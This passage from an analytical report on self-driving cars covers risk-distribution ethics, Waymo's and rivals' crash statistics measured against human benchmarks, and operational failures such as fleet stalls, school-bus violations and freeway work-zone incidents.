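| 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The middle position causes the fewest collisions, 8 instead of 11. Keeping two metres from the cyclist causes the fewest deaths overall, but two and a half times as many deaths among people in cars as the middle position. A company that cared only about its passengers would pass the cyclist at one metre. The robotaxi could also slow down and wait behind the cyclist, which would lower every risk in the table but hold up traffic and perhaps tempt the driver behind to overtake.

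A single overtake doesn't look like a moral dilemma. In the middle position, the cyclist's chance of dying is 1 in 125 million. But Waymo may now provide about 48 million rides a year, and a fleet that size would make nearly 100 million overtakes if it passed two cyclists per ride.

Engineers had thought about how cars should weigh risks. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) cites patents in which Google and Waymo describe scoring each possible action by multiplying the size of each risk by its probability and adding up the results. Another Google patent describes a car that moves away from a truck on one side even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other. But patents don't show what cars on the road do, and these don't specify who decides how bad each outcome is.

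Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 Germans to position a self-driving car between two other road users, knowing that the middle was safest overall and that any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by about two of 99 steps for each extra person. They did much the same when they imagined themselves in the self-driving car, although moving it slightly increased their own risk. They gave a cyclist only marginally more room than a car with one occupant, and that difference may have been due to chance.

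People in the earlier American surveys had not wanted to buy a car that would sacrifice them. The Germans may have been more generous because the risk was tiny, or because nobody asked whether they would buy such a car. Either way, the conflict between passengers and everyone else may be milder in ordinary driving than in the dilemmas.

These choices involve more than safety. Himmelreich points out that damages in US law depend partly on the victim's lost income, so a manufacturer that wanted to limit its payouts would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

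### Germany's rules

The debate did influence policy. In 2017 a German government commission issued 20 ethical rules for automated driving, which Chen and colleagues describe as the first such guidelines from any government. The commission put human life ahead of property and said that cars must not choose between people based on personal characteristics.

Lin anticipated this in the 2016 chapter, where he noted that Germany's constitution begins with human dignity and the right to life, and doubted that German law could allow a car to choose a victim by age. Saving the young was one of the Moral Machine players' strongest preferences, and the commission had ruled it out a year before the results appeared. Engineers can follow the rule easily because a car doesn't need to know people's ages to brake for them.

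A rule about how much room to give a cyclist is much harder to write. A later European Commission report, which Krügel and Uhl cite, at least raised the subject. It recommended that cars adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users and drew attention to how cars continually distribute risk.

### Scoring the prediction

MIT Technology Review's forecast was wrong. Waymo's service has spread to many cities even though nobody has solved the dilemma. Driverless cars did arrive late, but mainly because the technology was difficult. There is little sign that disagreement over whom the cars should sacrifice delayed them.

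Bonnefon and colleagues made a narrower prediction, that people would be less willing to buy driverless cars if governments required the cars to sacrifice passengers. This remains untested because no government is known to have imposed such a requirement. And most people who use driverless cars hire them for a single ride, so they never choose which kind to buy.

Lin was mostly asking a moral question. He compared the dilemmas to experiments that send spiders into space to see how they spin webs, which are useful even though no spiders live there. Rahwan likewise said in PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?* that the Moral Machine was meant to make people see that the choice is difficult. But Lin also expected real cars to need crash-optimization, and Rahwan and some colleagues proposed using the players' answers to automate ethical decisions.

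Lin and the others were right that programmers would have to decide in advance how to trade one person's safety against another's, but the debate concentrated on a kind of crash that has hardly ever happened, if at all. Uber made such a trade-off with its one-second braking delay, which favoured people in and behind the car over anyone in front of it. There seems to have been no public discussion of the delay until after Herzberg's death.

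## Were driverless cars safer than human drivers?

In 2015, most people who worried about self-driving cars cared less about trolley problems than about whether the cars would hurt more people per mile than human drivers do. There is now plenty of evidence about injuries involving Waymo's robotaxis, and it is favourable. There is still little evidence about deaths, and very little of any kind about other companies' cars.

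### Four possible answers

In their January 2015 white paper, Sivak and Schoettle graphed deaths per mile against the driver's age. The curve for human drivers is U-shaped, with the lowest rates in middle age. A self-driving car drives the same way whoever is in it, so they drew its risk as a horizontal line and asked how high the line would be.

| Case | Death rate if every vehicle were self-driving |
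|---|---|
| 1 | Zero |
| 2 | Above zero, but lower than that of the safest human drivers |
| 3 | The same as that of the safest human drivers |
| 4 | Higher than that of the safest human drivers |

Case 4 is broad. A car could be safer than the average driver and still fall into it, because the comparison is with an experienced, middle-aged driver.

Sivak and Schoettle rejected Case 1 because some crashes begin with another person's mistake, a failed brake or sudden fog, and because they expected complicated sensors and software to add faults of their own. They would not choose between the other three cases. They thought safety might worsen while driverless and conventional cars shared the road, because human drivers rely on experience to guess what other drivers will do and often make eye contact to check, which they cannot do with a computer. They expected this period to last for decades,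 since the average American car was 11.4 years old.

### The first 1.2 million miles

Nine months later, *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, by the same researchers (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015), reported 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles of autonomous driving, 99% of it by Google. That was 9.1 crashes per million miles, nearly five times the 1.9 that US police recorded for ordinary vehicles.

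Much of the gap came from differences in crash reporting. California required test companies to report any damage at all, while drivers often don't report a dented bumper. Schoettle and Sivak used a federal estimate that 60% of damage-only crashes and 24% of injury crashes go unreported, which raised the human rate to 4.1. The test cars still crashed about twice as often, but they were never at fault. Eight of the 11 crashes were rear-end collisions, and in eight the self-driving car was stopped or moving at 5 mph or less. Four people had minor injuries.

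The 95% confidence intervals were 4.5 to 16.3 crashes per million miles for the test cars and 3.5 to 4.7 for human drivers. Because these overlapped slightly, Schoettle and Sivak said they could not rule out that the test cars were safer. That was a little too cautious statistically, because at the human rate of 4.1 the test cars should have had about five crashes, and the chance of 11 or more was only about 1.4%. Bad luck was therefore an unlikely explanation, but the correction for unreported crashes by human drivers may well have been too small for a fair comparison with a company that recorded even minor collisions.

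A later analysis supports this. In 2017, Eric Teoh and David Kidd of the IIHS counted only crashes serious enough for a police report and found that Google's cars had a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers (described in Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). This narrower definition of a crash reversed the earlier result.

The 1.2 million miles were enough to roughly estimate the rate of minor crashes, but not of more serious ones. At the rates Waymo now uses for comparison, human drivers would average about 0.25 serious-injury crashes over that distance.

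### How many miles would settle it

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they were no deadlier than people. They took the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the death rate r is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The rule of three, with the exact value −ln(0.05) in place of 3, then gives the distance:

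N = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that drove about 275 million miles without a death would have shown, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than that. With n deaths, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√n, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

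By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, the miles with no human driver or safety operator in the car. That is almost exactly RAND's distance, but the record is not free of deaths. At least three people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding Tesla ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. A man in one of the other cars died.
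- In Tempe, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and, according to the company, had stopped for pedestrians. A second car then hit the rider and drove away, Particle News reported.
- In Dallas in August 2026, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

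None of the three crashes appears to have started with a mistake by the Waymo. The Dallas crash began much like the Cruise crash of 2023.

Three deaths in 271.3 million miles is 1.1 per 100 million, the same as the US average, but the two rates measure different things. The national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. The Waymo rate includes every death in a crash involving a Waymo, even if two other vehicles were also involved. Because the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, the national death rate understates how often a typical driver is involved in a fatal crash.

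The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. In the areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo was in three, including one after June in a city that its mileage total doesn't cover. This is encouraging, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be in three or fewer about 15% of the time.

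Waymo publishes no separate estimate for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. It instead cites a simulation in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the simulation itself, and a test built from human crashes can't reveal crashes that only a computer would cause.

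### Waymo's injury record

Serious-injury crashes are about ten times as common as fatal ones, so they can show sooner whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The table shows Waymo's crashes through June 2026 and the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The first three rows are calculated from Waymo's rounded percentages.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
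|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Per million miles, Waymo had 0.01 serious-injury crashes against a human benchmark of 0.21, and 0.67 crashes with any injury against 3.77.

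The gap is too wide for luck to explain, even with a count of only three serious crashes. The 95% confidence interval for that count is about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. The results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, it had none where human drivers would have had about ten, which is strong evidence. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

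Waymo counts every crash it reported to NHTSA where something touched one of its cars, whoever was at fault. This includes crashes where another vehicle hit a Waymo that had stopped in the road, but not those where the Waymo was parked in a valid space. The human benchmark uses crashes that police recorded on ordinary streets in the same counties, with more weight given to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human injury rate to match. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons may understate its advantage.

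Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo applied this method to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. By June 2026, when the mileage had grown nearly fivefold, the intersection reduction was still 96%, with 15 such crashes against 404 expected.

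Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew. However, the rate per mile had fallen, and most of the crashes were minor.

### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo's employees wrote most of the research on Waymo's safety, and critics cited by Quartz have asked for more independent evaluations. Teoh and colleagues, who are not connected with Waymo, provided one in July 2026, though they had to use Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports.

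Researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate. Seven more crashes had no recorded injury severity, and counting all of them as injury crashes changes the reduction to 72%.

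The two analyses differ on San Francisco. Waymo found its largest reduction in injury crashes there (90%), while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in the city, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might be responsible. Comparing the two sets of human injury rates in the table shows another reason. The IIHS rates shown include Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

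| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, from IIHS data | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two benchmarks nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as the IIHS's. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo's gives extra weight to the crowded districts where its cars spend most of their time. Waymo's approach is more sensible in principle, since those streets are more dangerous for everyone, but it makes much of the 82% reduction depend on a statistical adjustment in San Francisco.

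The adjustment matters less than it might seem. The following table shows the reduction in injury crashes recalculated with less favourable assumptions. The IIHS rates cover four of Waymo's five cities, where Waymo had about 176 injury crashes.

| Human benchmark | Expected crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 1,024 | 82% |
| Waymo's, with no correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 74% |
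| IIHS rates, with the correction | 549 | 68% |
| IIHS rates, with no correction | 373 | 53% |

The last row almost certainly understates Waymo's safety advantage, because people leave some injury crashes unreported and Waymo drives mostly in busy areas. Even in that row, Waymo's injury crash rate is about half that of human drivers.

Insurance claims are another check, and they don't rely on police records. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims. In the first, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. In the second, over 25 million miles, it had nine property claims where human drivers would have had 78, and two injury claims where they would have had 26. The reductions were almost as large compared with people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, so Waymo's newer vehicles explain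 little of the difference. Liability claims also take blame into account, unlike Waymo's crash counts. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, still wanted credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before insurers priced automated miles differently.

Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of both the human crashes and the human miles, so their comparison is fair for ordinary streets, despite the objection in 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) that leaving out freeways, where crashes are rarer, distorts the picture of human drivers. The comparison doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo's cars came under new restrictions in November 2026. The 快科技 article also noted that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, but we can't tell whether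 its cars are any worse at night without knowing how much of their driving is at night.

A better objection is that Waymo's crashes may have been less severe partly because it drove more on slow streets. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes.

Empty cars also lower the injury count. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

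A robotaxi drives extra miles to reach its passengers, and the usual comparison per mile ignores this. At the rate of empty driving that Hubbard calculated for California, a passenger who leaves a car at home and takes a Waymo for 100 miles causes 192 miles of driving. That trip causes 65% fewer injury crashes than driving would have under Waymo's benchmark, but only 9% fewer under the benchmark least favorable to Waymo. The benefit is larger if the ride replaces an Uber.

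Critics also object to the average driver as a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Streetsblog USA called the human safety bar "way too low". Waymo says that the average is the right comparison for measuring how its cars change road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are reasonable, because a city can use the average to judge whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, but careful drivers need a different comparison to decide whether to ride in one.

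### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off, with a crossing guard nearby (Insurance Journal (2026), *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*). Waymo said the car braked hard from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the child (Jain (2026), *Tesla’s Robotaxi Rival Waymo Faces Fresh NHTSA Probe Following Pedestrian Incident*). The child had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The NTSB reported that a Waymo employee in Michigan called 911. Both the NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations.

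Waymo said, based on its own computer model of human reactions, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy it has at 6 mph. The Robot Report pointed out that the claim was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

The claim also leaves out whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. With the same braking force, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from 15.9 mph, because 17² − 6² = 253, which is about 15.9². A car going slightly slower than 15.9 mph and braking equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before it reached the child. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might have been going that slowly.

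Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have done much more harm. The Waymo probably did better than the average driver would have, but possibly worse than a cautious parent who knew the street.

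### Other companies' cars

Waymo's record doesn't show how safe driverless cars are in general. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough about its driverless mileage for researchers to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers can only roughly estimate the rates for other companies.

Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, 32 of them in San Francisco. Cruise said it had driven more than five million miles by the time it stopped in October 2023, so its rate was up to 8 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 1.56. The comparison relies on Cruise's own rounded mileage figure, and the two companies may have driven at different hours and in different districts, but a fivefold gap is hard to dismiss. Cruise's cars may well have crashed more often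 than human drivers.

Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without a human driver by late July 2026, 快科技 reported, less than a third of what the test cars had covered in 2015. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have had about one injury crash over that distance. A perfect record would therefore be very weak evidence of safety, and a few crashes could make Tesla look dangerous. Tesla's early robotaxi rides had an employee on board to supervise, so they don't show how safe the cars are without supervision.

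*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), by Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan, proposed two tests meant to assess driverless cars without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Outsiders could run both without access to the software. The first checks basic skills, like a driving test. The second puts the car in simulated traffic where the other drivers do dangerous things much more often than real people do. If they cut in dangerously 1,000 times as often as in reality, for example, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This gives an unbiased estimate of the real crash rate with far less driving, as long as the simulated drivers are otherwise realistic.

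Part II (2026) reports the results for Autoware, a free driving system that many researchers use. It passed 6 of the 14 skill tests and, in simulated traffic, crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average driver. It hit pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk in 79% of the test runs. In the simulations, Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact location of everything around it, so the crashes resulted from how it used that information. A Tesla with the customer version of Full Self-Driving passed all ten of its track tests, but with so few tests, a car that failed a quarter of the time would have passed all ten about one time in 18. The researchers did not test a Waymo.

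### Which case, and for whom

Waymo's injury record fits Case 2, a risk above zero but below that of the safest human drivers. Suppose its San Francisco benchmark for serious injuries is as inflated as the IIHS data suggest it might be for injuries in general. Then even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes would be about a quarter of the human average. Middle-aged drivers are safer than average, but probably not four times safer.

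The graph showed deaths, however, and the evidence on deaths can't yet rule out case 2, 3 or 4. Waymo had three fatal crashes where six were expected, so its true rate could be anywhere from a tenth of the human average to one and a half times that average.

Sivak and Schoettle were right to reject Case 1. They were also right that self-driving cars would not necessarily be safer than an experienced driver, since Autoware falls far short and Cruise may have too. Their reason for doubt, that a computer might lack an experienced driver's sense of what other people are about to do, has not held up as well for Waymo. That skill matters a great deal at intersections, where Waymo has had one of its largest reductions in crashes. Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan institute where Sivak and Schoettle wrote their papers, singled out the intersection results as "particularly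 positive" in a statement that Waymo (2026) published.

Their warning about mixed traffic is harder to judge. If self-driving cars confused human drivers, people should run into them more often. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers, mainly because Waymo has so few crashes of other kinds. Teoh and colleagues likewise found that other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, though with only 13 such crashes the confidence interval just includes no difference.

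This is good evidence that people don't hit Waymos unusually often, but it doesn't cover crashes that a Waymo causes without being hit, such as when a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and strikes a cyclist. Waymo leaves those out because police records also omit them for human drivers. They wouldn't noticeably change a city's crash totals either, since robotaxis still do a small share of the driving. A better test would compare crashes between human drivers on streets where Waymos have become common with those on similar streets where Waymos are rare.

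## Stalled fleets, school buses and work zones: dangers that drew little attention in advance

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into lanes closed for roadworks. Nobody had been hurt in those incidents, and Waymo had a good injury record. Since 2022 robotaxis had also blocked fire engines, passed stopped school buses and stalled by the dozen on city streets. Forecasters around 2015 predicted some of these problems but wrote very little about others.

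### How a safe stop becomes a blocked street

When a driverless car's software can't interpret a situation, the car usually stops. On a quiet street this is sensible, since at worst the driver behind has to wait. Mary Cummings called stopping "an important safety feature" in IEEE Spectrum, but wrote that companies had found the stops unexpectedly hard to manage. A stopped car can block a junction for hours and keep emergency vehicles out. The cause may be trivial. In February 2023, a Waymo held up traffic in San Francisco because its back door was ajar.

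Stopping in the wrong place can also cause a crash. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi turned left across the path of a Prius, wrongly predicted that the Prius was about to turn, and braked in the middle of the junction. The Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars.

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to get stuck cars moving. They look through the car's cameras, answer questions such as whether a lane is open, and may suggest a route, but they generally don't steer. If remote help fails, the company sends someone to drive the car away.

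This arrangement can fail in two ways. If a car loses its connection, it cannot send a request for help and the staff cannot see what is around it. If too many cars send requests at once, the staff cannot answer them all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 800 cars in a city, each car needs help once every two hours, and each request takes an employee one minute to answer. Ten employees can answer 600 requests an hour, which is more than the 400 they would normally receive. But if a power cut leaves all 800 cars needing help at once, those ten employees need 80 minutes to reach the last car, which may need help again at the next dark traffic light. Answering every request within two minutes would take 400 employees, and nearly all of them would be idle on a normal day.

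Engineers call this kind of event a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many vehicles at once because they share software, maps or a network. Human drivers also get confused, but rarely many at once for the same reason.

### San Francisco, 2022 to 2025

San Francisco's fire department first had trouble with individual cars. In April 2022 a fire engine on its way to a fire pulled into the opposite lane to pass a rubbish lorry and met an oncoming Cruise car. The car stopped but did not get out of the way, so the fire engine had to wait until the driver moved the lorry. City officials later told a state regulator that this had slowed the response to a fire in which people were hurt.

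According to IEEE Spectrum, Cruise cars drove through active firefighting and rescue scenes and over fallen power lines, and a firefighter had to break a window to remove one of the cars. Waymo's cars had similar problems. By August 2023, the fire department had recorded more than 50 robotaxi incidents that year.

Cruise's cars also stalled in groups. In 2022 about 20 of them lost contact with the company's remote centre and trapped a driver among them. On 11 August 2023, the day after the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo expand, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said a music festival several miles away had overloaded the mobile phone network.

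On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Cars in Waymo's much larger fleet stalled and snarled traffic, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and said that they crossed more than 7,000 of them on 20 December. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go. Although no single car did anything very strange, the requests came in faster than staff could answer, and cars waited in the road. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when the service was new. They were probably a good idea for a few dozen cars, and Waymo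 promised to adapt them to the service's current size.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The largest known stoppage happened in China three months later. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March that robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped. Police reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind.

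Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. The app still showed the trip as under way, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic rushing past. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Apollo Go offered Lu that ride free, another free ride and two 20-yuan vouchers.

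Police suspected a "system failure", and Baidu gave no public explanation at first. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the failure was more likely in the link between the cars and the company's computers than in the driving software. If so, the cars could probably still detect the road and steer. Zhu thought they should have pulled over by themselves. Pulling over is a much better default for a large fleet than stopping on the spot, but it is harder on an elevated road with no hard shoulder, and it can be dangerous too, as Cruise's crash of October 2023 showed.

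In April, Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that China's industry ministry and other agencies had responded by suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles and telling local governments to tighten their safety reviews. Companies could not expand their fleets or start new test projects. The suspension also applied to Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide, which were not involved in the outage, and their share prices fell. It is unclear whether the suspension was still in force in December 2026.

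After Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018, Arizona suspended only Uber's testing. An outage in which nobody was reported hurt delayed a national industry more than the first pedestrian death did, though the comparison is rough because the two countries regulate very differently.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must usually stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too soon.

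Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software moved a car out of the way if it was obstructing a "priority vehicle", such as a public bus or school bus. This feature had caused no known trouble with school buses until Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past it.

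The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. Waymo recorded the first known violation on 22 September, found the cause in October and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. It linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Human drivers frequently pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board also considered that rate before deciding on the recall.

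School districts counted more violations than that. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's district documented 19 and Atlanta's recorded six, and that in one of the Austin cases a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked. The agency said that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The correction may still have helped a lot, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months, and about nine months of school followed the fix. If the cars met school buses equally often throughout, slightly more than half of the violations would have come after the fix even if it prevented three quarters of those that would otherwise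 have occurred. Waymo's fleet also grew, which would push that share higher. The later incidents do show that the correction didn't solve the problem. NHTSA is also investigating what caused them, which may have nothing to do with the original fault.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Within six months its cars were driving into work zones.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
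|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six separate events, cars drive past ramp closure signs into work zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Freeway rides begin again with corrected software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
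| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the source for the events up to June. In it, Waymo said the Bay Area incidents happened because the software either failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The fix was meant to improve the software on both points and to slow the car down if it might be in a work zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

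This did not work well enough. In early November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to get past highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 as they ran a "traffic break", in which police slow all the lanes behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of it.

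The California DMV cited both incidents, and a spokesman told KQED that they had followed earlier restrictions and corrections (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then voluntarily stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and said that nobody had been hurt on Route 101. It continued to test on freeways with a trained person in the car, and its rides on ordinary streets were unaffected.

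The two November recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished correcting that fault on 6 November.

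Waymo had dealt with floods in a similar way that spring. It told NHTSA (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, the company tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and changed its maps.

One of the main advantages of Level 4 is that a company can keep its cars away from conditions they can't handle. This works fairly well for floods, because forecasters can usually predict heavy rain, but less well for roadworks. Although a company can mark a planned closure on its maps if the road authority announces it accurately, crews also move cones during the night, and police can start a traffic break anywhere.

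### Why crash statistics miss these failures

Most of these incidents involved no collision, so they don't appear in Waymo's main safety figures, which count crashes. If a Waymo drives past a school bus while a child is crossing and doesn't hit the child, the trip still counts as safe in those figures.

A run of harmless incidents is weak evidence of safety when the danger is rare. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 freeway incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Even if each had carried a 20% chance of a collision, there would have been about a 9% chance (0.8¹¹) of no collisions at all. Several cars sometimes entered the same closure, so these incidents are weaker evidence than 11 independent ones would be.

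Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and sometimes kill road workers. Police record few of the harmless cases, so there is no human benchmark for them. People outside Waymo would need to know how many freeway miles its cars drove before and after the June correction to tell whether the cars enter closed lanes more often per mile than human drivers do, or whether the correction lowered the rate.

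When driverless cars block a street, the person harmed may be somewhere else. Cummings warned in 2023 that the public might reject driverless cars if one of them kept a dying person from reaching hospital in time. That August, San Francisco's fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a man who had been hit by a human driver and later died. Cruise replied that its video showed a clear lane beside its cars and that the ambulance had left as soon as the patient was on board. Even if the delay contributed to his death, it would be recorded as a death caused by the human driver and would not count as a Cruise crash.

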